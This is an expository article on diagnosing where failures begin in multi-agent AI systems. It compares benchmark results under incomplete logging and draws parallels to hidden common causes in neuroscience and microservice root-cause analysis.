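The models seem to attribute the failure to the earliest step that visibly went wrong. If the choice of reference is missing, that step is the resolver, which returns the wrong record. In the sparser views, it is the update, and when only the structure remains, it is the check that reports an error. Each loss of information can therefore move the blame further from the origin of the failure, to a component that worked correctly.

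Suspecting the resolver is not foolish. A reader who can see the record that came out, but not the reference that went in, can't rule out a faulty lookup. The mistake is to present it as the single origin when the same record would also fit a bad choice at an earlier step. The models had the option of answering that the evidence was insufficient, and hardly ever took it here. With the structural view, by contrast, 47.7% of the answers were abstentions. The metadata view contains more information than the structural one, and it replaced most of that hesitation with a definite wrong answer. (In a separate test that asked models to abstain on ambiguous traces, two of the five never did so on the more detailed ones.)

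For a team that acts on such diagnoses, a consistent error is worse than a random one. Random errors would be spread over many components, and engineers might notice the inconsistency. If 98% of the reports identify the resolver as the cause, they appear to confirm one another, and someone is likely to rewrite the resolver.

### A second kind of fault

All of these failures involve a bad reference, so Zhu and Pu also ran a small pilot with a different fault, in which one component accepts evidence that nobody has reconciled. A comparable error at the support desk would be finding two conflicting addresses for a customer and continuing without settling which was right.

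The pilot has five base cases, each with one clean version and five faulty versions that differ only in which component accepts the evidence. With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model tested, found the origin in 23 of the 25 faulty runs. When the decisions were missing, it still detected 96.7% of failures but found the origin in none of the runs, and it mostly blamed the symptom that all five faulty versions shared. Without the decisions, the five faulty versions of a case are identical, so always naming the same one of the five components would have been right in 5 of the 25 runs.

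Although the pilot used only twenty-five runs and one model, it reduces the chance that the main result depends on some quirk of delayed references. But in both experiments, Zhu and Pu designed the faults so that only the decision field distinguished one origin from another. A real bad decision may leave other clues, for example in the wording of a later message, and losing the record of the decision would then harm the diagnosis less.

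### Failures that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark by running three agent systems on ordinary test tasks and keeping the 220 of 380 runs that failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for every task, accounts for 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, accounts for 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that edits code, accounts for 44.

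Chen and colleagues recorded these runs by placing a small program between the agents and the language model. The program copied every request and response, along with the tool calls it could observe, and required no change to the agents' code. The resulting traces contain each component's inputs and outputs. They also include metadata, which here means the task instruction, the agents' configuration, and a description of the system with its code.

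The next table shows the results of withholding some of this. In the first method, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read the entire trace at once. In the second, it worked as an agent that could look up individual steps. In both, it also received the correct answer to the original task, or the test results for coding tasks.

| Available record | Component, read at once | Step, read at once | Component, with lookup | Step, with lookup |
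|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve step accuracy by "up to 76%". This is a relative gain, from 0.17 to 0.30 ($0.30/0.17 \approx 1.76$). The increase is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct diagnoses out of 220. They also describe the same difference as a 76% drop, but going from 0.30 to 0.17 is a 43% drop. The gain is large for a change in logging alone, though full traces still leave about 70% of the failure origins unfound.

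Inputs matter more than metadata. The losses from omitting each don't simply add up, probably because inputs and metadata overlap. The task instruction, for example, usually appears in both. Finding the right component depends less on either, perhaps because a reader can often infer which component was responsible for a kind of work without knowing exactly when it went wrong. Replaying part of the run raised step accuracy a little further, to 33.3%.

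### What an agent's output leaves out

Who&When, the older benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains logs of what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they responded to. Chen and colleagues reviewed its 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, about 39 cases, a developer could not reliably identify where the failure began from such a log. When they reran the original system on one case to recover the missing inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared.

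At the support desk, the agent's message attaching `lopez-2` to the job would look the same whether intake or the agent had made the mistake. Only the prompt the agent received could show which one had. In a longer run, the prompt may also include a summary of earlier messages, and the summary may have left something out. A log of outputs shows the order in which the agents wrote, but not what each had read.

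Chen and colleagues add that recording more of an agent's reasoning would not fill this gap. Who&When already contains some reasoning text, but it lacks the instructions for each role, the history visible at each call, and anything the surrounding software inserted into the prompt.

Their figure of 21% is a judgement about what developers could reliably do, made by a team with a competing benchmark to promote. But the accuracy scores support the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues reduced their own traces to outputs, GPT-4o found 16% of the failure steps by reading the whole trace at once, close to its 12.5% to 13.5% on Who&When. The best method in the original study by Zhang and colleagues reached 14.2%. Incomplete logs may therefore cause some of the poor performance that researchers have attributed to weak models.

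### Full traces of natural failures

Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the TraceElephant traces, leaving out two whose labels had no usable step number. With the text visible, the models found 9.6% to 24.3% of the decisive steps and 16.1% to 41.7% of the responsible components. With all the text redacted, they found none. This supports the finding that content matters, but the test removed everything the agents read or wrote, not just their decisions. TraceElephant has no matched pairs of origins, so nobody can use it to measure the effect of decisions alone in the same way.

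Even with the text visible, the models did worse than they had with planted origins, where they found up to 97.2%. They also did worse than GPT-4o had done for Chen and colleagues, despite being much newer. One possible reason is that Zhu and Pu shortened every request to 3,000 characters by cutting out the middle, so even their full trace had gaps.

Other research has found a similar difference between planted and natural failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a mistake. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program to rank steps by the words and character sequences they contain. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained one on the internal activations of a language model as it reads the trace. The table compares accuracy on both kinds of failure for these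 two programs, a recent language model that Jin and colleagues tested, and the rule of always blaming the last step.

| Method | Planted failures in *Who&When Pro* | Natural failures in TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 91.4% | 35.7% (Captain-Agent), 27.0% (Magentic-One) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 63.6% | 29.4% (Captain-Agent), 15.9% (Magentic-One) |
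| Always the last step | 49.4% | 2.3% |

The last row explains part of the gap. In nearly half of Duan and colleagues' planted failures, the mistake is in the final step, so it can't affect later steps. These traces are also short, averaging about 6 steps against 27 in TraceElephant. The way researchers plant mistakes may also contribute to the gap. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the planted failures, their program still found 86.8% of the origins, so it may be detecting something about the form of an injected step. Training matters too, since one set has thousands of labelled failures to learn from and the other has only a couple of hundred.

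This doesn't undermine Zhu and Pu's comparisons between views, because the planted fault is the same in each. But a complete log is not enough reason to expect 97% accuracy on real incidents. Long runs are hard to diagnose in general. On the 1,140 hand-labelled long failures in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the best method found the exact origin in 24.1% of cases from complete trajectories.

### Blame also drifts in complete traces

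Even when the trace includes the origin of a failure, a later step can look more suspicious. When the decisive step fell in the last third of a failed Magentic-One run, GPT-4o identified it 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the middle third and 8% for the first. Many of Magentic-One's failures begin early. Chen and colleagues suggest that the system explores and replans for a long time, so a bad early plan may have no visible effect until a later action fails. The position of the failure made little difference in the other two systems, so the problem may depend on how a system is built.

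Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this shift of blame to later steps "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. Those attempts look worse than the click that caused them. In another, a simple error score was highest for the final message, which only repeated a wrong answer from earlier in the run.

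Their method tries to pass the suspicion back. It gives each step $i$ a base score $S_i$ for how much it resembles an error, judging by a language model's internal activations. It then measures how much of that model's attention goes to step $i$ when it processes a later step $t$, and calls this weight $w_{i,t}$. The final score is

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma \, \frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t} S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

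where $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much suspicion flows back. A step therefore scores higher if the later steps that rely on it look wrong. On one part of Who&When, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On another benchmark it barely helped, moving accuracy from 61.4% to 61.8%, so contamination can't be the main difficulty everywhere.

These experiments also complicate the case for recording inputs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used only the outputs in TraceElephant, yet the best version of their method found 42.6% of the decisive steps in Captain-Agent's failures and 30.4% in Magentic-One's, without the correct answer to the original task. GPT-4o, also without the answer but with the full trace, found at most 25.9% and 27.5%, even when it could replay part of the run. The test sets were small, at about 43 and 46 runs, and the method used some labelled failures to choose its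 settings. Still, a better method can evidently make up for some missing information. The study didn't test how much better the method would do with the inputs.

### When the labels are uncertain

A low score can also result from doubtful labels. TraceElephant's annotators at first agreed less about which step caused a failure than about which component did. They later all agreed on every label, but another team might still choose different steps.

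*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) reviewed 29 failures from Who&When and considered the labels of 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, the fault lay between two agents. For example, one orchestrator told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the review found no clear error at the labelled step.

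GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. With so few cases the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that scores on natural failures understate what models can do when a failure has one clear origin. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the uncertainty by keeping the views of several experts. Experts may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure because they have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

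## How unrecorded components create false causal links

Even without the decisions, Zhu and Pu's traces showed every component that took part in a run. Real systems often contain components that take part but leave no trace of their own. An unrecorded component that affects two recorded ones is a hidden common cause. The two recorded components will tend to fail together, and an investigator can easily conclude that one made the other fail. Neuroscientists know this problem well because they study how neurons affect one another but can usually record only a small fraction of them at once.

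### Two neurons and a hidden third

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To look for a connection between two neurons, researchers can test whether one's spikes predict the other's a moment later. This test can indicate a connection that doesn't exist when both neurons receive signals from a third that nobody recorded. Neuroscientists call this the common input problem.

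Three simple units are enough to produce it. Let a hidden unit $Z$ have random activity with mean 0 and variance 1 at every time step. Its signal reaches $X$ after one step and $Y$ after two, and each adds its own independent noise, also with variance 1:

$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + f_t$$

$X$ and $Y$ have no connection. But $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ both contain $Z_{t-2}$, so their covariance is 1. The variance of $X$ is $1 + 1 = 2$. A researcher who predicts $Y$ from the previous value of $X$ will therefore find a slope of

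$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y_t, X_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Var}(X_{t-1})} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This looks like a connection of strength 0.5 from $X$ to $Y$, when the true strength is 0. More data make the researcher more certain of this false connection, because the 95% confidence interval narrows from about 0.33 to 0.67 after 100 time steps to 0.498 to 0.502 after a million.

A better analysis of the same recording wouldn't help. Consider a second circuit without $Z$, in which $X$ has random activity with variance 2, and $Y$ really does receive half of it, plus noise with variance 1.5. Both units again have variance 2, and their covariance is again 1 at a delay of one step and 0 at every other delay. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two circuits produce any recording of $X$ and $Y$ with exactly the same probability, so no one can tell from the recording which circuit produced it.

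Recording $Z$ as well solves the problem. The best prediction of $Y_t$ then gives $X_{t-1}$ a weight $b_X$ and $Z_{t-2}$ a weight $b_Z$ that satisfy

$$2b_X + b_Z = 1, \qquad b_X + b_Z = 1$$

The solution is $b_X = 0$ and $b_Z = 1$, which is the true circuit.

### Recording different neurons in turn

The numbers in those two equations are variances and covariances, each involving at most two units. A researcher who can record only two units at a time could therefore still solve the equations by recording $X$ with $Z$, then $Y$ with $Z$, then $X$ with $Y$.

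In *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on a simulated network of 50 neurons. The first 16 had no connections to one another, but many pairs of them received input from the same neurons among the other 34. The simulation ran for 500 million time steps, so a lack of data could hardly explain any errors. When they recorded only the 16 neurons, they inferred many connections that didn't exist.

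Soudry and colleagues then spread the same number of observations over the whole network, recording each neuron in a random 32% of the time steps. The persistent false connections disappeared. They now had less than a third as much data on each of the 16 neurons and observed any given pair together only about 10% of the time, but they could account for the other 34 neurons.

The method works if the choice of which neurons to record is unrelated to their activity, and if each neuron and each pair of neurons is recorded many times. The two neurons in a pair can be recorded together or one step apart. Moving a microscope steadily across the tissue misses some pairs, because neurons that are far apart never appear together. Soudry and colleagues suggest two scanners that move at different speeds, which would eventually cover every pair.

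Partial recording also takes much longer. The time required grows roughly with $N/p^2$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $p$ is the share recorded at once, so halving that share roughly quadruples the recording time. In a 5.5-hour simulation with 1,000 recorded neurons, the method found 99.9% of excitatory connections of about median strength when all 1,000 were recorded at once, 34.9% when a fifth were recorded at a time, and 16.1% when a tenth were. The network also contained 200 neurons that were never recorded. They did little harm here, but Soudry and colleagues warn that stronger input from such neurons could distort the result.

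Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, sets out when separate recording sessions can be combined. With a linear model and unlimited, noise-free data, the sessions determine every connection if four things are true:

- Each pair of neurons appears together in at least one session.
- No neuron's activity is an exact weighted sum of the others', so the covariance matrix has an inverse.
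- The connections stay the same from one session to the next.
- Outside input to the network is unrelated to the neurons' current activity.

Covering every pair can take many sessions. For 12 neurons, each with a one-in-three chance of appearing in a given session, Simeon's formula gives 72 sessions for at least a 95% chance of covering every pair. If each neuron's chance of appearing is two in three, it gives 18.

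Simeon tested the method on simulated networks of up to 30 neurons. With 12 neurons and a third of them recorded in each session, the basic estimate had an error of 0.592, slightly worse than the 0.54 that Simeon gives for chance. Adding constraints, such as a ban on negative connections, reduced the error to 0.307. With two thirds of the neurons recorded in each session, the error fell to 0.094, the same as when all of them were recorded. Even with every neuron recorded, the method could fail when nothing stimulated the network from outside, because the neurons' own rhythms didn't vary enough to separate their effects.

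The fourth condition didn't fully hold even in these simulations. Part of the input came from rhythm-generating circuits that responded to the network's activity, and this caused 3.5 times as much error as the linear approximation did. The method has not been tested on real neurons, whose connections can also be inhibitory.

### Hidden relays

An unrecorded neuron can also pass signals from one recorded neuron to another. In *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018) showed that the measured interaction is, to a good approximation, the direct connection plus a contribution from every path that leads from the first neuron to the second through hidden ones.

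Suppose neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2, and nobody records neuron 3. Let $J_{ij}$ be the total effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$, added up over time, and let $\gamma_3$ be how strongly neuron 3 responds to its input. The measured effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is

$$J^{\text{measured}}_{21} = J_{21} + \frac{\gamma_3 \, J_{23} \, J_{31}}{1 - \gamma_3 \, J_{33}}$$

The term $J_{33}$ is the effect of neuron 3's recent spikes on its own activity, such as the short rest a neuron needs after it fires. Because the signal through neuron 3 takes longer to arrive, neuron 1 appears to excite neuron 2 briefly and then inhibit it, although the direct connection only excites.

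Brinkman and colleagues then built a second circuit with nearly the same measured interaction. Here neuron 3 doesn't inhibit itself, but neuron 1 also excites a fourth neuron, which inhibits neuron 3. The made-up strengths below, with $\gamma = 1$ throughout, show how the totals can match.

| | Three-neuron circuit | Four-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of 1 on 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Direct effect of 1 on 3 | 1 | 1 |
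| What restrains neuron 3 | Its own effect on itself, −0.5 | Inhibition through neuron 4, −1/3 |
| Resulting activity of 3 | 1 / 1.5 = 2/3 | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |
| Effect of 3 on 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Measured effect of 1 on 2 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

In both circuits, a researcher would measure a weak connection where a strong one exists, and couldn't tell from the measurement whether neuron 4 exists. The two circuits differed slightly, so a researcher might be able to tell them apart with a very long recording, but Brinkman and colleagues warn that this could take an impractical amount of data.

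The effect of hidden neurons depends on how strong the connections are. In simulated networks of $N = 1{,}000$ neurons, Brinkman and colleagues found that hidden neurons hardly changed the measured connections if connection strengths were proportional to $1/N$. With stronger connections, proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the typical error reached about half the typical strength of a true connection when most neurons were hidden. This error depends on the fraction of neurons recorded, so recording 100 neurons instead of 10 helps little if the network has millions.

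If neuron 1 affects neuron 2 through an unrecorded relay, stimulating neuron 1 will still change neuron 2, and a researcher who infers a direct link is wrong only about the route. If the two neurons merely share an unrecorded input, stimulating neuron 1 will not affect neuron 2. Similarly, when two components appear linked, an engineer who repairs the first may also fix the second if a relay connects them, but not if they only share an input.

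### Services that vanish from the call graph

Large online systems often consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another. In a system with tracing, each request carries an identifier from service to service, and each service writes a span. Diagnostic software joins these spans into a call graph, a map of which service called which.

A service without tracing writes no span and may not pass the identifier on. Suppose a shop's checkout service calls a payment service that has no tracing, and the payment service runs out of memory. Checkout slows down because it is waiting for payment, but the payment service is missing from the call graph. A method that follows slow calls through the graph will stop at checkout and rank it as the most likely cause.

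Such gaps are common. Closed-source software may offer no way to add tracing, and engineers often lack the time to add it to every new service. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps in all three demonstration systems used to test its method. In Train Ticket, a booking system, only 27 of 64 services have tracing. If faults were equally likely in every service, a method that could name only those 27 would be right at most 42% of the time. Sock Shop, an online shop, has no tracing, and two of the existing methods in the comparison, PDiagnose and HeMiRCA, couldn't run on it. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, Pham's doctoral thesis (2026), also explains that methods that require a call graph can't diagnose anything without one.

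TORAI avoids the call graph. Most services without traces still produce metrics, such as processor use, and many write logs. TORAI turns all the available telemetry into time series and measures how many standard deviations each one moves from its normal average. It uses these measurements to give each service separate scores for metrics, logs and traces. It groups services with similar scores and ranks the groups by severity. Within each group, it looks for services whose changes appear to cause the changes in the others.

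Pham and colleagues created 270 failures by injecting six kinds of fault, such as memory leaks and network delays, into five services in each system. They repeated each combination three times. The table compares how often TORAI and the best existing method ranked the faulty service among their top three.

| System | Services with tracing | TORAI, first place | TORAI, top three | Best rival, top three |
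|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 7 of 11 | 83% | 95% | 89% (CIRCA) |
| Sock Shop | 0 of 11 | 84% | 96% | 96% (BARO) |
| Train Ticket | 27 of 64 | 77% | 92% | 82% (BARO) |

BARO, which looks for changes in each time series separately, matched TORAI's top-three score on Sock Shop but ranked the faulty service first in only 7% of failures. The results aren't reported separately for faulty services with and without tracing, so it is unclear how much of TORAI's lead comes from handling blind spots rather than from being a better method in general.

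The 10 real incidents came from an internet provider with more than 50 million users, which supplied metrics and traces but no logs. TORAI ranked the cause among its top three in all 10 incidents, BARO in nine and PDiagnose in eight. BARO ranked the cause first in seven incidents and TORAI in six. With so few incidents, these differences could easily be due to chance.

In another test, which they ran only on TORAI, Pham and colleagues removed traces from more and more of the services that had them. In Online Boutique, TORAI ranked the faulty service first in 64% to 89% of failures, depending on how many traces were missing, and in 80% when none were left. In Train Ticket, its average score over the top one to top five places fell from 89% with the original traces to 71.6% when 70% of the traced services had lost theirs, then rose to 83% when all the traces were gone.

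### When missing data count as healthy

Oddly, TORAI does better with no traces than with some. Pham and colleagues attribute this to noise from incomplete traces. Another possible reason is that TORAI gives a missing source a score of 0, the same as a source that showed no change.

Suppose service A has a fault that slows down service B, and their scores put them in different groups. (The scores below are invented.)

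| Traces available for | A: metrics, logs, traces | A's average | B: metrics, logs, traces | B's average | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9, 6, 8 | 7.7 | 7, 5, 7 | 6.3 | A |
| B only | 9, 6, 0 | 5.0 | 7, 5, 7 | 6.3 | B |
| Neither | 9, 6, 0 | 5.0 | 7, 5, 0 | 4.0 | A |

When only B has traces, the zero makes A look less abnormal than it is, and the service that A slowed down is blamed instead. When neither has traces, both get the same zero and A ranks first again. Averaging only the sources that exist would give A 7.5 in the second row and keep it first. Pham and colleagues didn't test that change, so it is unknown whether it would remove the dip in Train Ticket.

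*ARMOR* (Qian, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence against filling gaps with zeros. When the program collecting a service's metrics crashes, putting zeros in their place makes the service look healthy but idle. In the paper's tests of an earlier neural network called ART, such fixed values moved failing services into the same cluster as normal ones, even when the remaining logs and traces contained signs of trouble.

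Qian and colleagues' own system, ARMOR, marks missing data with a placeholder and learns to give it less weight than real data. They had data on 343 failures from two systems, trained on the earlier ones, and compared ARMOR with ART on the last 40%. For the comparison, they retrained ART with missing data and let it use the best of three ways to fill the gaps. When all the metrics were missing, ARMOR was over 60% more accurate than ART, in relative terms, at finding the faulty component. Not all of this advantage comes from the placeholder, since ARMOR differs from ART in other ways and was already 13% to 23% more accurate with complete data.

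Missing data can also be a clue, because heavy traffic can overload a service and its monitoring at the same time. Qian and colleagues therefore expect telemetry to disappear during the incidents that engineers need to diagnose. This breaks Soudry and colleagues' first condition, that what gets recorded must be unrelated to what the system is doing. An average over the remaining data would then mostly describe the system when it isn't overloaded.

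### Two agents with one memory

AI agents can share components that nobody logs. Suppose the support company has one agent that changes addresses and another that issues refunds. Neither agent affects the other, but both look up customers in a memory store of notes from earlier conversations, and the store produces no telemetry. In 10% of runs, it returns notes about the wrong person. Each agent then fails 80% of the time, compared with 2% when the notes are about the right person.

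| Runs | Refund agent fails when the address agent fails | Refund agent fails when the address agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 66% | 4% |
| Store returns wrong notes | 80% | 80% |
| Store returns right notes | 2% | 2% |

If engineers repaired the address agent completely, the refund agent would still fail in 9.8% of runs, as often as before. But an investigator can see only the first row and, if the address agent always acts first, would naturally conclude that its mistakes spread to the refund agent. TORAI wouldn't find the store either, because it can rank only services that produce some kind of telemetry.

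A shared model endpoint, the address to which both agents send their prompts, can have the same effect. If a provider changes the model behind it but keeps the same name, both agents may start making new mistakes on the same day, and the trace will not show why.

Hidden components are easier to find in agent systems than in recordings of neurons. Engineers can often find one by reading the system's code and configuration, which would show that both agents have access to the same store. Text also carries more information about its source than a spike does. If the trace includes each agent's full input, and the same wrong note appears in both inputs before the agents have exchanged any messages, the investigator has good reason to suspect a shared source.

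In other respects, agents are harder to study. Soudry and colleagues assumed fixed connections whose effects add up, and had 500 million time steps to measure them. An agent run may have only a few dozen steps, and one agent's influence on another can change with the wording of a message. A failure might also require a combination of causes, such as a wrong note and an ambiguous ticket, that an investigator would miss by comparing components two at a time.

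A company could still borrow rotating coverage by logging the store with the address agent in some runs, the store with the refund agent in others, and the two agents together in the rest. It would have to choose the runs in advance and at random, because keeping only the failed ones would bias the comparison. Over many runs, this could reveal that the store explains why the agents fail together. But each run's record would still lack one of the three components, so when a customer asks why a refund went to the wrong person, the record of that run may not include the store.

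## Explanations that fit the record but name the wrong mechanism

A wrong explanation for a failure can account for everything in the record, and so look well supported, because different mechanisms can produce the same record. Some methods of analysis also favor one mechanism whether or not it is the real one. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from neuroscience, where researchers can simulate a circuit, hide most of it from an analysis, and compare the resulting explanation with the circuit they built.

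### One diagnosis for two circuits

Neuroscientists often train a small artificial network to reproduce recordings from an animal's brain, then study that network in place of the brain. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, 2024) tested this approach on two simulated circuits. Both circuits add up a signal over time, as an animal might when weighing evidence for a decision. They therefore have to hold a running total for much longer than a single neuron's activity lasts.

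The first circuit is a line attractor. One pattern of activity feeds back into itself with just enough strength to replace what leaks away, so the total stays where it is. The second is a feedforward chain, in which no pattern sustains itself. Each one passes its activity to the next and fades, and the memory lasts for as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain. Both circuits follow the same equation:

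$$\tau \frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + bu$$

Here $z$ is the activity of the neurons, $u$ is the signal, $b$ is how the signal enters, and $\tau$ is how long a neuron's activity lasts on its own. The matrix $J$ holds the connections. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda$ measures how strongly one pattern of activity sustains itself, and that pattern fades with a time constant of $\tau / |1 - \operatorname{Re}\lambda|$. The time constant is $\tau$ for an eigenvalue of 0 and $50\tau$ for 0.98. The line attractor has one eigenvalue tuned to 1, while all the chain's eigenvalues are 0.

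Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a model with five internal variables to each recording. Both models reproduced their recordings very well. The team classified the models using a score from *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023). The score is $\log_2(\hat\tau_1/\hat\tau_2)$, where $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants in the fitted model. A score above 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts more than twice as long as the next, and it counts as a sign of a line attractor.

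Both models scored above 6, so their slowest patterns lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The diagnosis was right for the first circuit and wrong for the second. A researcher who had tried the method only on real line attractors would have concluded that it works.

### Why the fitted model contains a loop

A chain of five variables can hold a memory for only about $5\tau$. If the recorded memory lasts longer, a five-variable model can fit it only with an eigenvalue close to 1, which means a pattern that sustains itself. The real chain had many more neurons, so it could hold the memory without a self-sustaining pattern.

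Qian and colleagues also worked out which connections a fit arrives at in a simpler case, where random noise drives the circuit and the recording is unlimited:

$$\hat A = P B S P^\top \left( P S P^\top + \rho I \right)^{-1}$$

$B$ holds the true connections, $S$ is the covariance of all the neurons' activity, $P$ picks out the recorded neurons, and $\rho$ is a penalty on large connections. If the researcher records every neuron and $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\hat A$ equals $B$. Otherwise, it helps to split the neurons into recorded ones ($r$) and hidden ones ($h$). With no penalty, the formula becomes

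$$\hat A = B_{rr} + B_{rh}\, S_{hr}\, S_{rr}^{-1}$$

The first term is the true set of connections among the recorded neurons. The second is all the input from hidden neurons to recorded ones, attributed to whichever recorded neurons best predict the hidden activity. A hidden common cause can therefore appear as a connection between two recorded neurons, and a hidden chain can appear as a loop.

The loop is easiest to see when a researcher records only the last neuron of a chain. That neuron has no connection to itself, but the fitted model contains only one neuron, so it has to represent all the input from the rest of the chain as a self-connection.

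| Neurons in the chain | True self-connection | Fitted self-connection | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $1\tau$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | $1.5\tau$ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | $3.5\tau$ |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | $11.3\tau$ |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | $35.7\tau$ |

Qian and colleagues proved that the same happens with any fixed number of recorded neurons. As the hidden part of the chain grows, the fit keeps the true links among the recorded neurons but gives the neuron that receives the hidden input an added self-connection whose strength approaches 1.

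The method works for some circuits. If connections are symmetric, so that any two neurons affect each other equally, the fitted eigenvalues always lie between the smallest and largest true ones, and the fit can't produce a longer memory than the circuit has. A circuit that is almost a perfect line attractor, with a leading eigenvalue of $1 - \varepsilon$, also looks like one in the fit. The fitted eigenvalue is too low by an amount of order $\varepsilon D/d$, where $D$ is the number of neurons and $d$ the number recorded. At 5% coverage $D/d$ is 20, so $\varepsilon$ must be well below 0.05. Whether the method works depends on the connections of unrecorded neurons, which a researcher will seldom know.

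Qian and colleagues also tried three other common fitting methods on circuits whose neurons respond nonlinearly. All of them produced the wrong kind of dynamics, often a repeating cycle that the real circuit didn't have, so the false loops don't come from one faulty algorithm. Adding units to the fitted model to represent the unrecorded neurons didn't remove the problem. A preference for simple models makes it worse. Researchers usually choose the smallest model that accounts for most of the variation in a recording. Here that model would have had at most two variables, and a chain of two has even less memory than a chain of five.

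Nair and colleagues had written that a definitive test of their line attractor would require disturbing the neurons' activity. A line attractor and a chain should respond differently to such a disturbance, even if their undisturbed recordings look alike.

Similarly, suppose `lopez-2` keeps appearing in the support desk agent's jobs for an hour after the original ticket. The agent may be rereading the reference from its own notes in a loop, or a series of unlogged queues may be delivering it late. A log of the agent alone could look the same in both cases, but clearing the notes would fix only the loop.

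### Correct states with the wrong dynamics

Besides checking that an explanation fits the record, researchers could check whether it gives correct values for things the record leaves out. This stricter test is possible when they have simulated the system and know the hidden values.

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, ran it on the best-known model of a nerve cell. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a cell produces a spike by using three quantities that they couldn't observe, called $n$, $m$ and $h$. These gates describe how readily the cell's membrane lets potassium and sodium through. Each gate $x$ moves towards a target that depends on the voltage $V$:

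$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

Zang and colleagues simulated these equations and trained models on the current and voltage alone. They then fitted a simple function to predict the three gates from each model's internal state and the voltage. They scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The translation scored between 0.992 and 0.994 for the fast gate $m$ in simulated experiments that set the voltage from outside. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model had rediscovered $m$. Zang and colleagues then compared how $m$ changed over time in the model and in the true equations. At the same points in the same runs, the scores were 0.27 for models with three internal variables, 0.30 for five and 0.11 for six.

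Part of the explanation is that the first test was easy. The voltage setting alone predicted $m$ with a score of 0.976, so the models' internal states could add little. The second test is also much more sensitive to small errors. By the equation above, an error of $e_x$ in the estimate of a gate becomes an error of $e_x/\tau_x$ in its rate of change. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.1 per millisecond for a gate with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, but only 0.002 per millisecond for one with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The learned dynamics add their own error, which may cancel or reinforce the first. Two models with nearly identical gate scores can therefore differ widely in their dynamics.

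The second test was hard but could be passed. When Zang and colleagues tested the true gates rewritten in different coordinates, the scores were 0.995 and 0.970. They also compared two versions of a program that searches for equations, one that received the current or voltage the experimenter imposed and one that did not. Both recovered the gates about equally well in new kinds of experiment, with scores of 0.735 and 0.740. But when the experimenter controlled the voltage, the first version scored 0.63 on how its internal state changed and the second scored −0.12, which is worse than guessing the average.

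These results come from a simulated cell with fixed properties, and other models might do better. They still suggest that an incident report could correctly identify which customer a support agent had in mind at every step but be wrong about what made it switch from one to another.

### What a wiring diagram adds

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, looked for information that would lead a search to the right mechanism. They simulated a larval zebrafish that turns to follow moving stripes, and recorded all 36 units in the part of its circuit they wanted to explain. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate models as code, guided by how well each predicted the recordings. The researchers trained the candidates on three patterns of motion and held back a fourth.

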